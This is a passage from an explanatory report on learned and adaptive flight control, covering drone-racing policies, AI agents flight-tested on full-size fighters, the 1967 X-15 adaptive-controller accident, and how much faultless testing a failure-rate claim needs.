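Here $x$ describes the drone's motion, and $\phi$ is a neural network that captures how aerodynamic forces vary as the drone turns and accelerates. The network's outputs are called features, and $a$ is a list of 12 coefficients that weight the features according to the current wind.

Suppose there were only one feature, with a value of 0.5 newtons at the drone's current speed and tilt. With a coefficient of 1, the controller would predict an extra force of 0.5 newtons. If it measures 2 newtons, it raises the coefficient towards 4. The feature's value changes as the drone turns, and the controller multiplies each new value by the updated coefficient, so its predictions for the next part of the path also improve.

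To train the network, the team flew a drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. A drone leans further into a stronger wind, so the network could have identified each wind from the tilt and memorised six separate cases. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to predict the wind from the first network's features, and penalised the first network whenever the prediction was accurate. This removes information about the wind from the features, so that the coefficients represent it instead.

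In flight, the network's weights stay fixed and only the coefficients change. The update uses the error in the predicted force and the drone's deviation from its intended path. It also moves the coefficients slightly towards zero, which keeps them from drifting when the flight provides little information about them.

O'Connell and colleagues tested the controller on a figure-of-eight path in winds up to 12.1 metres per second. They compared it with a conventional controller that corrects accumulated error, and with INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion), which estimates the unexplained force from recent measurements without learned features. The table gives the average distance from the path in centimetres.

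| Wind (m/s) | Conventional | INDI | Neural-Fly, features from another drone | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including those well above its training range. But its advantage over INDI shrank from 54 per cent in still air to 35 per cent at 8.5 metres per second and 14 per cent at 12.1. The strongest test wind was twice as fast as the strongest training wind and exerted about four times the force. The learned features still helped in that wind, though much of the remaining performance probably came from continual adjustment, which INDI also does.

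The features also worked on a different aircraft. Those in the fourth column came from flights of a 1.4-kilogram drone, while the test drone weighed 2.6 kilograms. But the error rose by at most about a centimetre. Outdoors, with GPS instead of motion capture, Neural-Fly averaged 7.5 centimetres of error in winds up to about 5 metres per second.

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

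$$\max_t\left[\,C_1\|d\| + C_2\|\epsilon\| + C_3\left(\lambda\|a\| + \|\dot a\|\right)\right]$$

where $d$ is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, $\epsilon$ is measurement noise, $\dot a$ is how fast the right coefficients change as the wind changes, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards zero. The $C$s are constants that depend on the drone, the network and the controller's settings. Unlike the bounds for purely learned policies discussed earlier, this one stays finite in a wind absent from training. It does not say how large $d$ will be in that wind, however, and the flight itself is the first chance to find out. The proof also takes for granted that the motors deliver whatever force the controller requests. The test drone's maximum thrust was 2.2 times its weight, and the team leaves behaviour near that limit to further research.

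### RAPTOR and unfamiliar drones

Neural-Fly needs a conventional model of the drone it flies. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) aimed to train one policy that could fly almost any quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) without such a model.

Researchers generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes, motors and thrust, and trained a separate teacher policy for each by reinforcement learning. They then trained a single student network to imitate all the teachers. Each teacher flew only one drone, so it never had to work out which drone it was flying. The student receives the drone's position, velocity, attitude, rate of rotation and previous command, but not its mass or motor strength. A heavy drone and a light one can produce identical readings but need different motor commands, so the student has to infer the difference from how the drone responded to earlier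 commands.

A memory of 16 numbers makes this possible. At every step, the network updates these numbers from the latest readings and uses them to choose the next command. If full thrust produces less acceleration than usual, the numbers change and later commands become stronger. To check that the memory held information about thrust, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in held-out data.

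Without such a memory, a policy trained with domain randomisation has to fly even an agile drone as cautiously as the weakest one in its training range. This may be one reason the general racing policy of Ferede and colleagues passed fewer gates than policies trained for a single drone. On a 35-gram drone flying a figure-of-eight, RAPTOR nearly matched a policy trained specifically for that drone, with a tracking error of 19 centimetres compared with 17.

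The student policy has only 2,084 parameters and trained without any real flight data. Eschmann and colleagues flew it on ten real drones, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Several tests involved a flexible frame or different propellers on the same drone, which none of the 1,000 simulated drones had. The policy also flew outdoors in gusts of up to 10 metres per second and recovered after someone struck the drone from below and tipped it by more than 90 degrees. One drone followed a path while carrying 600 grams of water, but the team tested it with 1.2 kilograms only in a hover.

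Delays caused more trouble than unfamiliar physics. Some drones oscillated up and down, and the researchers reproduced the effect in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The policy uses changes in velocity to identify the type of drone, so a delay can distort both that identification and the immediate command. In simulation, a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, compared with at most 5 in training, stayed under control but flew at the wrong height. Limiting the ratio to 5 restored good tracking.

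These results are mostly tracking errors and individual demonstrations, which provide little evidence of how often the policy would crash. The researchers also kept some drones, especially the larger ones, below their limits to avoid crashes, so the evidence is weakest for the largest drones flying at their limits.

### SkyDreamer and its own parameters

RAPTOR's estimate of the drone is hidden in its memory, but SkyDreamer, which flies from camera images, produces estimates that engineers can read. A separate network first marks which pixels belong to gates. SkyDreamer then combines the marked pixels with measured rotation rates and motor speeds in a *world model*, a network trained to predict what will happen next.

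The world model is also trained to estimate quantities available only from the simulator, such as the drone's exact position, maximum motor speed and camera angle. In flight, it continually estimates these quantities, and the policy uses the same internal representation to choose motor commands. In simulated tests, the main motor estimates settled within about a second, before the drone reached the first gate. The world model estimated thrust and maximum motor speed well, but not drag.

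*SkyDreamer* describes a policy trained entirely in simulation. The team used real images mainly to make the simulated gate outlines as ragged as those from a real camera. In 15 flights of five laps each on three small real tracks, the drone completed all 75 laps. This count excludes one flight that the team aborted because the software did not register a gate as passed, a fault they then corrected. For one type of gate, they also had to cover an object in the hall that the vision network kept mistaking for a gate, so the result describes the system's performance in that hall after both fixes.

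One flight tested adaptation beyond the training range. As the battery ran down, the maximum motor speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, below the training minimum of 2,480. The limit had also stayed constant within each training episode. SkyDreamer detected the decline, changed its path and finished all five laps.

A larger track produced the opposite result. Five of six flights succeeded, all with the same drone, although it brushed a gate in three of them. The sixth flight, with a drone whose camera angles were outside the training range, crashed. SkyDreamer receives direct measurements of motor speed but has to infer the camera's angle from images, which may explain why it coped with one change and not the other. One flight in each condition is too few to confirm this.

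Neural-Fly, RAPTOR and SkyDreamer adapt in flight without changing their network weights, whereas Ren and colleagues' drone, described earlier, retrains its policy in the air. In the first three, the same sensor readings can still lead to different commands depending on what happened in the preceding seconds, which complicates the FAA's division between learned and learning AI. Testers of such controllers have to examine sequences of events, such as a gust followed by a loss of thrust, as well as each condition separately.

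### Races against human pilots in 2025 and 2026

Swift raced on a track that its developers could use for a week. The Abu Dhabi competition of April 2025 was a harder test of unfamiliar conditions, because the organisers supplied the drones, designed the track and banned external positioning systems. MonoRace, the winning entry from Delft University of Technology, became the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in an international competition, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025). ESA's laboratory had contributed to the early work on MonoRace's controller.

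MonoRace completed two laps of 11 gates in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 seconds in the semi-final. Human pilots in the later rounds took between 19 and 21 seconds when they finished. But none of MonoRace's three human opponents recorded a time against it, and MonoRace didn't record one in the final. The tournament is therefore good evidence of its speed but much weaker evidence of its reliability. Two other autonomous teams lost their quarter-finals to human pilots without recording a time.

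Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks with different balances of speed and caution. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88 per cent of 43 flights. A faster one, which won the time trial for autonomous drones, succeeded in five of seven flights. In simulation, all the networks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. The simulator predicted real completion times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not accurately model errors in the position estimate.

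Both crashes of the faster network began when vibration and thrust in hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the position estimate went wrong within moments. The team changed the software to use a prediction from the drone's physical model whenever the sensor reached its limit. The network succeeded in two of four flights before the change and in all three after it. Three flights are few, but the new software also estimated the drone's path correctly on recordings from the crashes.

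Camera problems caused two more crashes. The camera's cable picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images across ten flights. The drone completed one flight with half its images corrupted, but a flight with 75 per cent corrupted ended in a crash, as did another in which the camera failed completely.

Impacts also bent the flexible camera mount, so after a crash or repair the team flew the track with one of the safer networks to correct the assumed camera angles. A program calculated where each gate should have appeared in the images and adjusted the angles until the calculated and observed gates overlapped as much as possible. In one trial, it reduced an error of 2 degrees in each angle to less than 1 degree. This correction improves the position estimate without changing the policy.

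Swift and MonoRace both reached champion level, but their training methods were nearly opposite. Swift trained without varying the drone's physical properties and relied on residual models from real flights, while MonoRace used wide variation in simulation and no residual model of the drone's dynamics. MonoRace finished its fastest lap even though the measured forces at times differed from the simulator's by more than 30 per cent. In the simulated comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, however, the policy trained with randomisation could not complete a lap under realistic conditions. The two teams used different drones, ranges and position estimates, so the results don't show which method is better. They do show that residual models are one way of closing the sim-to-real gap, and that a controller can race at champion level without them.

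The next season ended in January 2026 with a best-of-nine final in which Minchan Kim, a world champion pilot from South Korea, beat a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). According to the trade site DroneDJ, the score was four wins each before the last race, in which the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds, according to the news agency Bernama.

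Kim won by only one race, so the result doesn't prove that humans are better, nor does Swift's record prove the reverse. As in Swift's losses, the drone was fast enough to win but lost because it hit something. Drones have also become better at racing one another. In April 2025, MonoRace could not detect other drones and flew into one in the four-drone race. The trade site DroneLife reported that by January 2026 the Delft team had won the main multi-drone race, which required collision avoidance.

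### What carries over to larger aircraft

The same methods can be used on full-size aircraft. Engineers can compare measured accelerations with a simulator's predictions, fit a correction and retrain, or estimate a loss of thrust in flight. Most of the crashes with a known cause came from problems with sensors, cameras or position estimates, which a team would miss if it randomised only mass, drag and thrust in simulation. Larger aircraft can carry better and duplicated sensors, which should make such faults rarer, but their simulators still need to include the faults that remain.

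Performance measured on small drones does not carry over directly to larger aircraft. For quadrotors with the same shape, density and thrust-to-weight ratio, thrust grows with the cube of width, turning force with the fourth power and resistance to rotation with the fifth, so a drone ten times as wide can change its rate of rotation only a tenth as fast. Swift could produce 4.1 times its weight in thrust. Many larger aircraft have far less thrust relative to their weight, and may be unable to perform the manoeuvre that a policy uses to recover a small drone tipped past 90 degrees. RAPTOR's heaviest test drone weighed about 75 times as much as its lightest, but a fighter weighs thousands of times as much as the heaviest.

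Aeroplanes also have a different flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and attitudes in which an aircraft can fly. When an aeroplane's wing stalls, the airflow changes abruptly, whereas a little more wind changes it gradually. Swift's method for correcting accelerations would be risky in a stall because it always averages the five most similar recorded moments, even if none of them is similar. If every recording came from normal flight, the simulator would apply a normal-flight correction to a stalled wing. Neural-Fly's 12 coefficients can adjust only the forces that its learned features describe, and features learned in normal flight may not describe a stall.

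The largest difference between small drones and crewed aircraft is that a drone team can learn from crashes. Swift's time-trial statistics include 483 laps from one week, and the most reliable MonoRace network flew 43 times with about one failure in every nine flights. No one could test crewed aircraft this way. Bahnam and colleagues found the accelerometer problem because the drone crashed, and they fixed it because they could fly the same turns again. A full-size test team would have to find such a fault on the ground or approach the dangerous manoeuvre gradually, with a pilot ready to take over. Those precautions protect people, but they also concentrate the data in the safest part of the flight envelope, so engineers have the least data for correcting the simulator where its errors could be most dangerous.

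## Flight tests and an accident in full-size aircraft

Since December 2022, AI agents have flown full-size fighters in the United States and Sweden, usually with a pilot on board who could switch the agent off. The developers have described these flights mainly in press releases, which name the aircraft and the task. Some also give the number of flights or *test points* (single planned manoeuvres or encounters). None of those summarised here gives a win rate or a measured difference between simulated and real performance.

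| Aircraft and agent | Date | Amount of flying | Opponent or target | Results announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, first agents | December 2022 | 12 flights | Simulated aircraft | "Some differences" from simulation |
| X-62A, dogfights | 2023 | 21 flights | Crewed F-16s | No takeovers by safety pilots in the dogfights |
| Gripen E, Helsing's agent | May–June 2025 | 3 flights | Crewed Gripen D | No scores |
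| X-62A, Have Remy | Announced February 2026 | Over 100 test points | Missile to evade | "Robust" transfer, no figures |
| X-62A, Have Heat | April 2026 | 8 flights | Crewed T-38 | 27 intercepts |
| VENOM F-16 | July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Agent controlled the aircraft |
| Gripen E, Saab's agents | Announced November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | "Validated", no figures |

An older accident is much better documented. In 1967 an X-15 rocket plane with a self-adjusting controller broke up, and investigators traced the controller's part in the loss almost second by second.

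### Twelve flights in December 2022

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 rebuilt so that its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that agents from two programmes flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. AFRL's agents fought at long range against a simulated aircraft. Agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme behind the AlphaDogfight Trials, fought at close range against simulated AI opponents. Both programmes' agents had to keep the real aircraft inside its permitted airspace.

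Flying a real aircraft against a simulated opponent is a sensible first test. The aircraft can't collide with the opponent, and the team can use the same opponent in flight as in the simulator. If the agent does worse than it did in the simulator, the cause is probably the aircraft, the air or the onboard systems.

DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that the team had varied the starting conditions, the simulated opponents and the simulated weapons. The Australian defence magazine ADBR quotes him as reporting no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The statement doesn't give the size of these differences, which could have ranged from an agent turning slightly more slowly than predicted to one losing a fight it had won in the simulator.

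Hefron's team also skipped a planned round of tests on smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more but gave up the chance to learn from crashes.

The flights also extended the cycle of flying, correcting and retraining agents to a fighter. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes. According to the AFRL, its team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official said that the data improved both the agents and the models of the aircraft, but the laboratory gives no before-and-after figures to support this claim.

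### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

The X-62A fought its first dogfights against crewed F-16s in 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the agents progressed gradually from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones in which the two aircraft met nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they were heading straight at each other, a safety pilot would have had 1.1 seconds to prevent a collision.

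The safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. This is the most informative result that the Air Force released, because it shows that the agents could manoeuvre close to an aircraft flown by a person without alarming the safety pilots. It does not show that the agents fought well, and the Air Force released no win-loss record to compare with the 5–0 victories in the AlphaDogfight simulator.

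The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. (The total seems to start with the agents' installation, so it probably includes some of the December flights.) Changing that much software without an accident is good evidence that the team's procedures worked. But the 21 flights tested a series of different versions, so a fault introduced between the 20th and 21st flights could have shown up only on the 21st. Kohler doesn't separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them, so it's unclear how much the agents themselves changed.

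Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that testing AI in the air could begin, and that every lesson from it applies to any other task. That is plausible for lessons about how to test, such as starting with defensive manoeuvres, but much less plausible for the agents' skill. The racing policies also flew their own track very well, yet they failed on every new one.

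### Have Remy and "robust" transfer

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced Have Remy, a project in which its own agent flew the X-62A to evade a missile. According to The Aviationist (2026), students at the Test Pilot School defined the missile scenario and helped shape the training, which used billions of simulated missions. They tried the agent in a detailed F-16 simulator and then flew it on the X-62A for over 100 test points. Lockheed's engineers compared its behaviour in flight with the simulation, corrected it and sent updates to the aircraft within hours.

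Lockheed describes the result as "robust sim-to-real transfer". "Robust" could mean that the agent performed about as well in the air as in the simulator, or that it also coped with conditions absent from training. The published design could support only the first, because the same students who defined the scenario for training also tested it. The announcement mentions no missile or fault that the developers deliberately kept out of training.

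Supporting a claim in even the first meaning requires success rates from both simulation and flight. Bahnam and colleagues published both for their MonoRace networks, but Lockheed gives only the number of test points, not how many the agent passed. Even if an agent succeeded in all of a hundred attempts, its true failure rate could still be far above what civil aviation allows.

The updates make the total harder to interpret, because only flights after the last update test the final version. The Aviationist says it is unclear whether the project repeated the cycle of tests and updates or completed it only once.

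In Have Remy, the students gave feedback on new monitoring algorithms that assess how closely an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation, which could supply the missing measurement. Suppose the simulator predicts that an agent will pass a missile at 900 metres, but it passes at 700. One such difference could be chance, but a hundred would show how large the gap usually is and in which manoeuvres it grows. Lockheed's announcement includes no such figures.

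### Have Heat and live sensor data

The X-62A's dogfighting agent had relied on position data sent by its opponent. In Have Heat, a test in April 2026, the agent did not receive that data. It steered towards a real T-38 training jet using data from a Lockheed Martin pod, carried by the X-62A, that detects aircraft by their heat. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights.

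Sensor problems had crashed several of the small drones, so a test with real sensors is more informative than another with simulated ones. Clouds, glare and vibration can affect a real sensor in ways its simulated version leaves out.

The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that Ron Fehlen, who runs Lockheed's advanced development division, said the AI could "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, which is needed to judge reliability. Twenty-seven intercepts in 27 attempts would show much greater reliability than 27 in 40. The announcement also doesn't mention whether the T-38 tried to escape or hide. If it flew steadily, the test was closer to the drone races on a familiar track than to a contest with an adversary.

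This is partly because the sensor data was classified. Publishing detection ranges would reveal what the pod can do, but the number of failed attempts would reveal much less.

A parallel project, Have Holidays, put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested rules meant to keep an agent within limits set by its operator. DefenseScoop gives no results for those rules either.

### Agents on ordinary fighters

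The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so engineers who use its flights to correct a simulator may also build its peculiarities into the simulator. Two other programmes have put agents on standard fighters.

In Sweden, the German company Helsing's agent Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes long-range fights against a crewed Gripen D on the third flight. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft using data from its own sensors and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. Nordic Defence Sector reports that a safety pilot was ready to take over. Helsing's Antoine Bordes estimated that Centaur had practised for the third flight with the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying, simulated in a few hours.

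The fights began at different distances, speeds and angles. Both fighters normally received extra targeting data from an airborne radar aircraft, and in some fights the team cut off Centaur's command-and-control data to see how it performed. Of the tests on full-size fighters described here, this comes closest to a deliberate test of robustness. Its value depends on whether Centaur had trained without that data and how much worse it performed without it, neither of which Saab and Helsing announced.

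Marcus Wandt, Saab's innovation chief and a test pilot, said after the flights that a human pilot's victory over an AI-supported opponent "is not a given". His opinion is informed, but the companies released no scores to support it.

By November 2026 Saab had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that they trained for millions of simulated flight hours and then controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios. Saab describes this ability as "validated under real flight conditions", but its announcement doesn't give the number of flights, identify an opponent or state a standard that the agents had to meet. Validation in engineering normally means checking a system against a stated need, so without those details the claim shows only that the agents flew and that Saab was satisfied with the results.

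The American programme, VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), is converting a group of standard F-16s. According to the U.S. Air Force, the modified aircraft began flying in June 2026 to check that the new equipment worked safely, and an agent took control in July. DARPA (2026) describes a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. The announcement does not include the number of flights or any results.

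DARPA will use these F-16s in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is developing agents for long-range combat between groups of aircraft. Having several F-16s could help researchers test whether a policy corrected on one aircraft flies equally well on the next, which they could not do with the X-62A alone. If it does, the policy has probably learned about F-16s in general.

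Brigadier General James Valpiani, then DARPA's manager for AIR, was more cautious than the companies. "Many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI," Valpiani said, referring to the confusion of modern warfare. Two years earlier, as head of the Test Pilot School, Valpiani had said that the X-62A dogfights showed AI flight could be done "safely and responsibly". The two statements are compatible because the dogfights took place in reserved airspace with a pilot watching the agent. Having a pilot there made the tests safer, but it did not make the agent more trustworthy on its own.

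### How the X-15's controller adjusted itself

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air, and then glide back to a landing. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes. Only the third of the three X-15s had a self-adjusting controller, the MH-96.

The MH-96 adjusted one number, the *gain*, for each of the aircraft's three axes of rotation. It did this by a fixed rule, without a neural network or training data. The gain sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. If the nose is rising 1 degree per second faster than the pilot has commanded, a gain of 0.5 moves the tail surfaces by half a degree.

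The right gain depends on the aircraft's speed and the density of the air. At high speed in dense air, a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply, so a high gain makes the controller overcorrect, first one way and then the other. In thin air the same movement does very little, so the controller needs a high gain. Engineers usually measure the airspeed and pressure and look up a suitable gain, but the MH-96 needed no such measurements. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls just began to oscillate, then held it there. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the control loop becomes unstable. The gain fell when these oscillations were larger than a preset level and rose when they were smaller.

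The MH-96 worked well across a very wide range of flight conditions. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. In 65 flights, it had only two lasting faults that affected its performance. The aircraft's handling also did not change when ground crews added and removed wing-tip pods, fitted a distorted tail surface, and coated one side of the tail with half an inch of heat-resistant material. On the simulator, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable even when NASA's engineers made the airframe unstable.

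However, the rule used the size of an oscillation in one frequency band as an indirect measure of how close the aircraft was to instability. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements also contain frequencies in that band, so they could lower the gain when the aircraft was stable. A very large, slow command could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, causing the gain to rise too far.

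Engineers had already seen both problems. In the ground simulator, a sharp stick movement at high altitude could lower the gain enough to switch off the small rockets that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for its tail. The team added a filter against slow, large signals and changed the switching rule so that a brief dip in gain would not turn the rockets off. The opposite problem had appeared in flight. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the controller was using all the available tail movement for pitch.

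### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the third X-15 on its 65th flight. It carried several experiments, including a motor-driven probe in the right wing-tip pod that had not operated on a high-altitude flight before. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give times for the main events, here counted from the release:

| Minutes and seconds | Event |
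|---|---|
| 1:00 | The probe's motor begins arcing at about 90,000 feet and disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for a computer and instruments |
| 1:33–1:53 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, and the nose starts to drift slowly to the right |
| 2:44 | Ground control reports the aircraft past its peak, at about 261,000 feet |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to manual control of the steering rockets |
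| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The tail surfaces begin to swing back and forth at full speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, use the flight recordings to explain the controller's part in this. The electrical noise repeatedly pushed the gains down and slowed their recovery. The steering rockets switched on only when the average gain reached 90 per cent and switched off when it fell to 60 per cent, so the low gains kept them off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. Within the atmosphere, low gains would have mattered little, because the aircraft flew acceptably even at minimum gain.

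Nothing in the cockpit showed that the rockets had switched off. When they first did, there was still enough air for the tail to work, so Adams would not have felt the difference. Later, the rockets happened to come back on just before each planned manoeuvre, and the aircraft responded normally.

After the peak, Adams took manual control of the rockets and apparently misread the main attitude display, which was in the less familiar of its two modes. His commands turned the nose further to the right. The automatic rockets would have resisted this if they had been on. By 240,000 feet the aircraft was at 90 degrees to its path, and it began to spin.

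The spin then produced the opposite error. All three gains rose to their maximum because large stick commands and fast rotation hid the oscillation that normally lowered them. A separate safety circuit, meant to detect a failed gyroscope, also treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees per second as a failure and shut off the yaw damping.

Adams came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and was falling into thicker air. The gain needed to drop quickly, but it stayed at maximum and the pitch control became unstable. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, so each full cycle took about a second and a half. The same surfaces controlled roll, so Adams had no effective control of pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

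### How much of the blame belongs to the controller

Investigators have consistently treated the controller as one of several causes. Thompson and Welsh point out that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation. But they conclude that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical limits. "The system functioned as designed," they write, but the design had not allowed for this combination of conditions and the pilot's response to them.

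Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the organisation. No one had required the probe to pass environmental tests before it flew, because managers did not class it as critical to flight. Ground controllers had warning signs within a minute or so of the arcing but kept telling Adams the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think ground control could very likely have saved the aircraft by abandoning the mission. They also attribute its destruction to the loads from the oscillation of the MH-96 controller, which they believe Adams would probably have prevented by disengaging the MH-96 after switching to manual control.

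The original accident board suggested that Adams may have been prone to disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) instead emphasises that failures in the power supply, controls and instruments shaped his decisions. "Pilot error" is therefore a poor summary, because Adams was acting on information that these failures had corrupted.

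Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later offered a different explanation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, based on a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, spun and dived, much as the real one had, but the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived, and they concluded that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with the modern controller.

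That conclusion is too strong. The recordings published by Thompson and Welsh show that electrical noise had pushed the gains down, which caused the steering rockets to switch off. A controller that can compensate for a weak tail surface may not cope with false signals. The simulator also reproduced much of the accident from what was probably the wrong cause, so reproducing an accident in simulation doesn't establish what caused it.

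### What the X-15 can and cannot tell about neural networks

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. One accident can't provide a failure rate for today's learned policies. The X-15's MH-96 controller also differed from a frozen policy because it adjusted its gains throughout every flight. The most similar modern system is probably Neural-Fly, which also adjusts a few numbers in flight.

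However, much of the accident's mechanism does not depend on how the controller was built. The MH-96 coped with large changes in the aircraft and the air but not with a false signal. A neural network trained with randomised physics but accurate inputs could have the same weakness. The team's earlier repair also resembles what happened in the Go experiments. Engineers had stopped stick movements from switching off the rockets, but electrical noise then switched them off in a slightly different way.

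The controller's good record also covered only about 13 hours, from 64 flights of about 12 minutes each. Those flights included a very wide range of speeds and heights, but none had this much electrical noise followed by a spin. Most of the conditions in the accident had occurred before, but not together, so testing each one separately would probably not have revealed the problem.

Adams could have overridden the automatic switching of the rockets or disengaged the controller, but had no indication that either was necessary. The X-62A's safety pilots have an easier task because they can concentrate on watching the agent, whereas Adams was flying the aircraft and running experiments. But they too can act only on a fault they notice. An agent drifting away from its simulated behaviour may look normal from the cockpit until there is little time left, so there is good reason to develop monitoring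 algorithms like those in Have Remy. For the X-15, a display showing the actual gain beside the gain expected at that height might have been enough.

A neural network would be harder to monitor in this way. The MH-96 had three gains, each with a physical meaning, and engineers could tell from a recording when one was too high or too low for the conditions. A policy with thousands of weights has no single number that engineers could read like this. Investigators could replay the recorded inputs through the network to see which commands it produced, but that alone would not explain why it produced them.

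## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

A policy that never failed in testing may still fail in service, and a short calculation limits how often. Suppose the policy fails in each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the highest failure probability still compatible with a faultless run is the one that would produce such a run one time in 20:

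$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. If all of Have Remy's hundred or so test points had succeeded, they would support only the claim that the failure rate was below about 3 per cent. The X-15's self-adjusting controller had flown 64 times without losing the aircraft before the flight that killed Michael Adams. By the same rule, that record showed only that it would lose the aircraft on fewer than about one flight in 21. A single failure during the trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

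Counting each flight hour as a trial gives the faultless flying behind the limits that civil aviation sets:

| Target failure rate | Faultless flight hours | One aircraft flying non-stop | 100 aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
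| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A company with a hundred cheap drones could complete the testing in the first row of the table in a weekend and the testing in the second within a year, but nobody can complete the testing in the last row before an aircraft enters service.

### Trials that resemble service

The rule holds only if the trials are random draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet in operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attach the same condition to any prediction from test results. A hundred passes through one manoeuvre on a calm morning provide little evidence about the failure rate in other conditions. Flight-test teams can't simply draw conditions at random, because they have to approach dangerous ones gradually.

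Faultless trials bound the failure rate only if they sample the same distribution of conditions the agent will meet in use. When an adversary picks the conditions, there is no fixed distribution to sample, so the bound no longer holds. The simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues studied almost never lost to a blocker that moved at random, but usually lost to one trained against it. A million more games against the random blocker would not have revealed this weakness.

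### The case against proving such rates by testing

The one-in-a-billion target is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that just meets it still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

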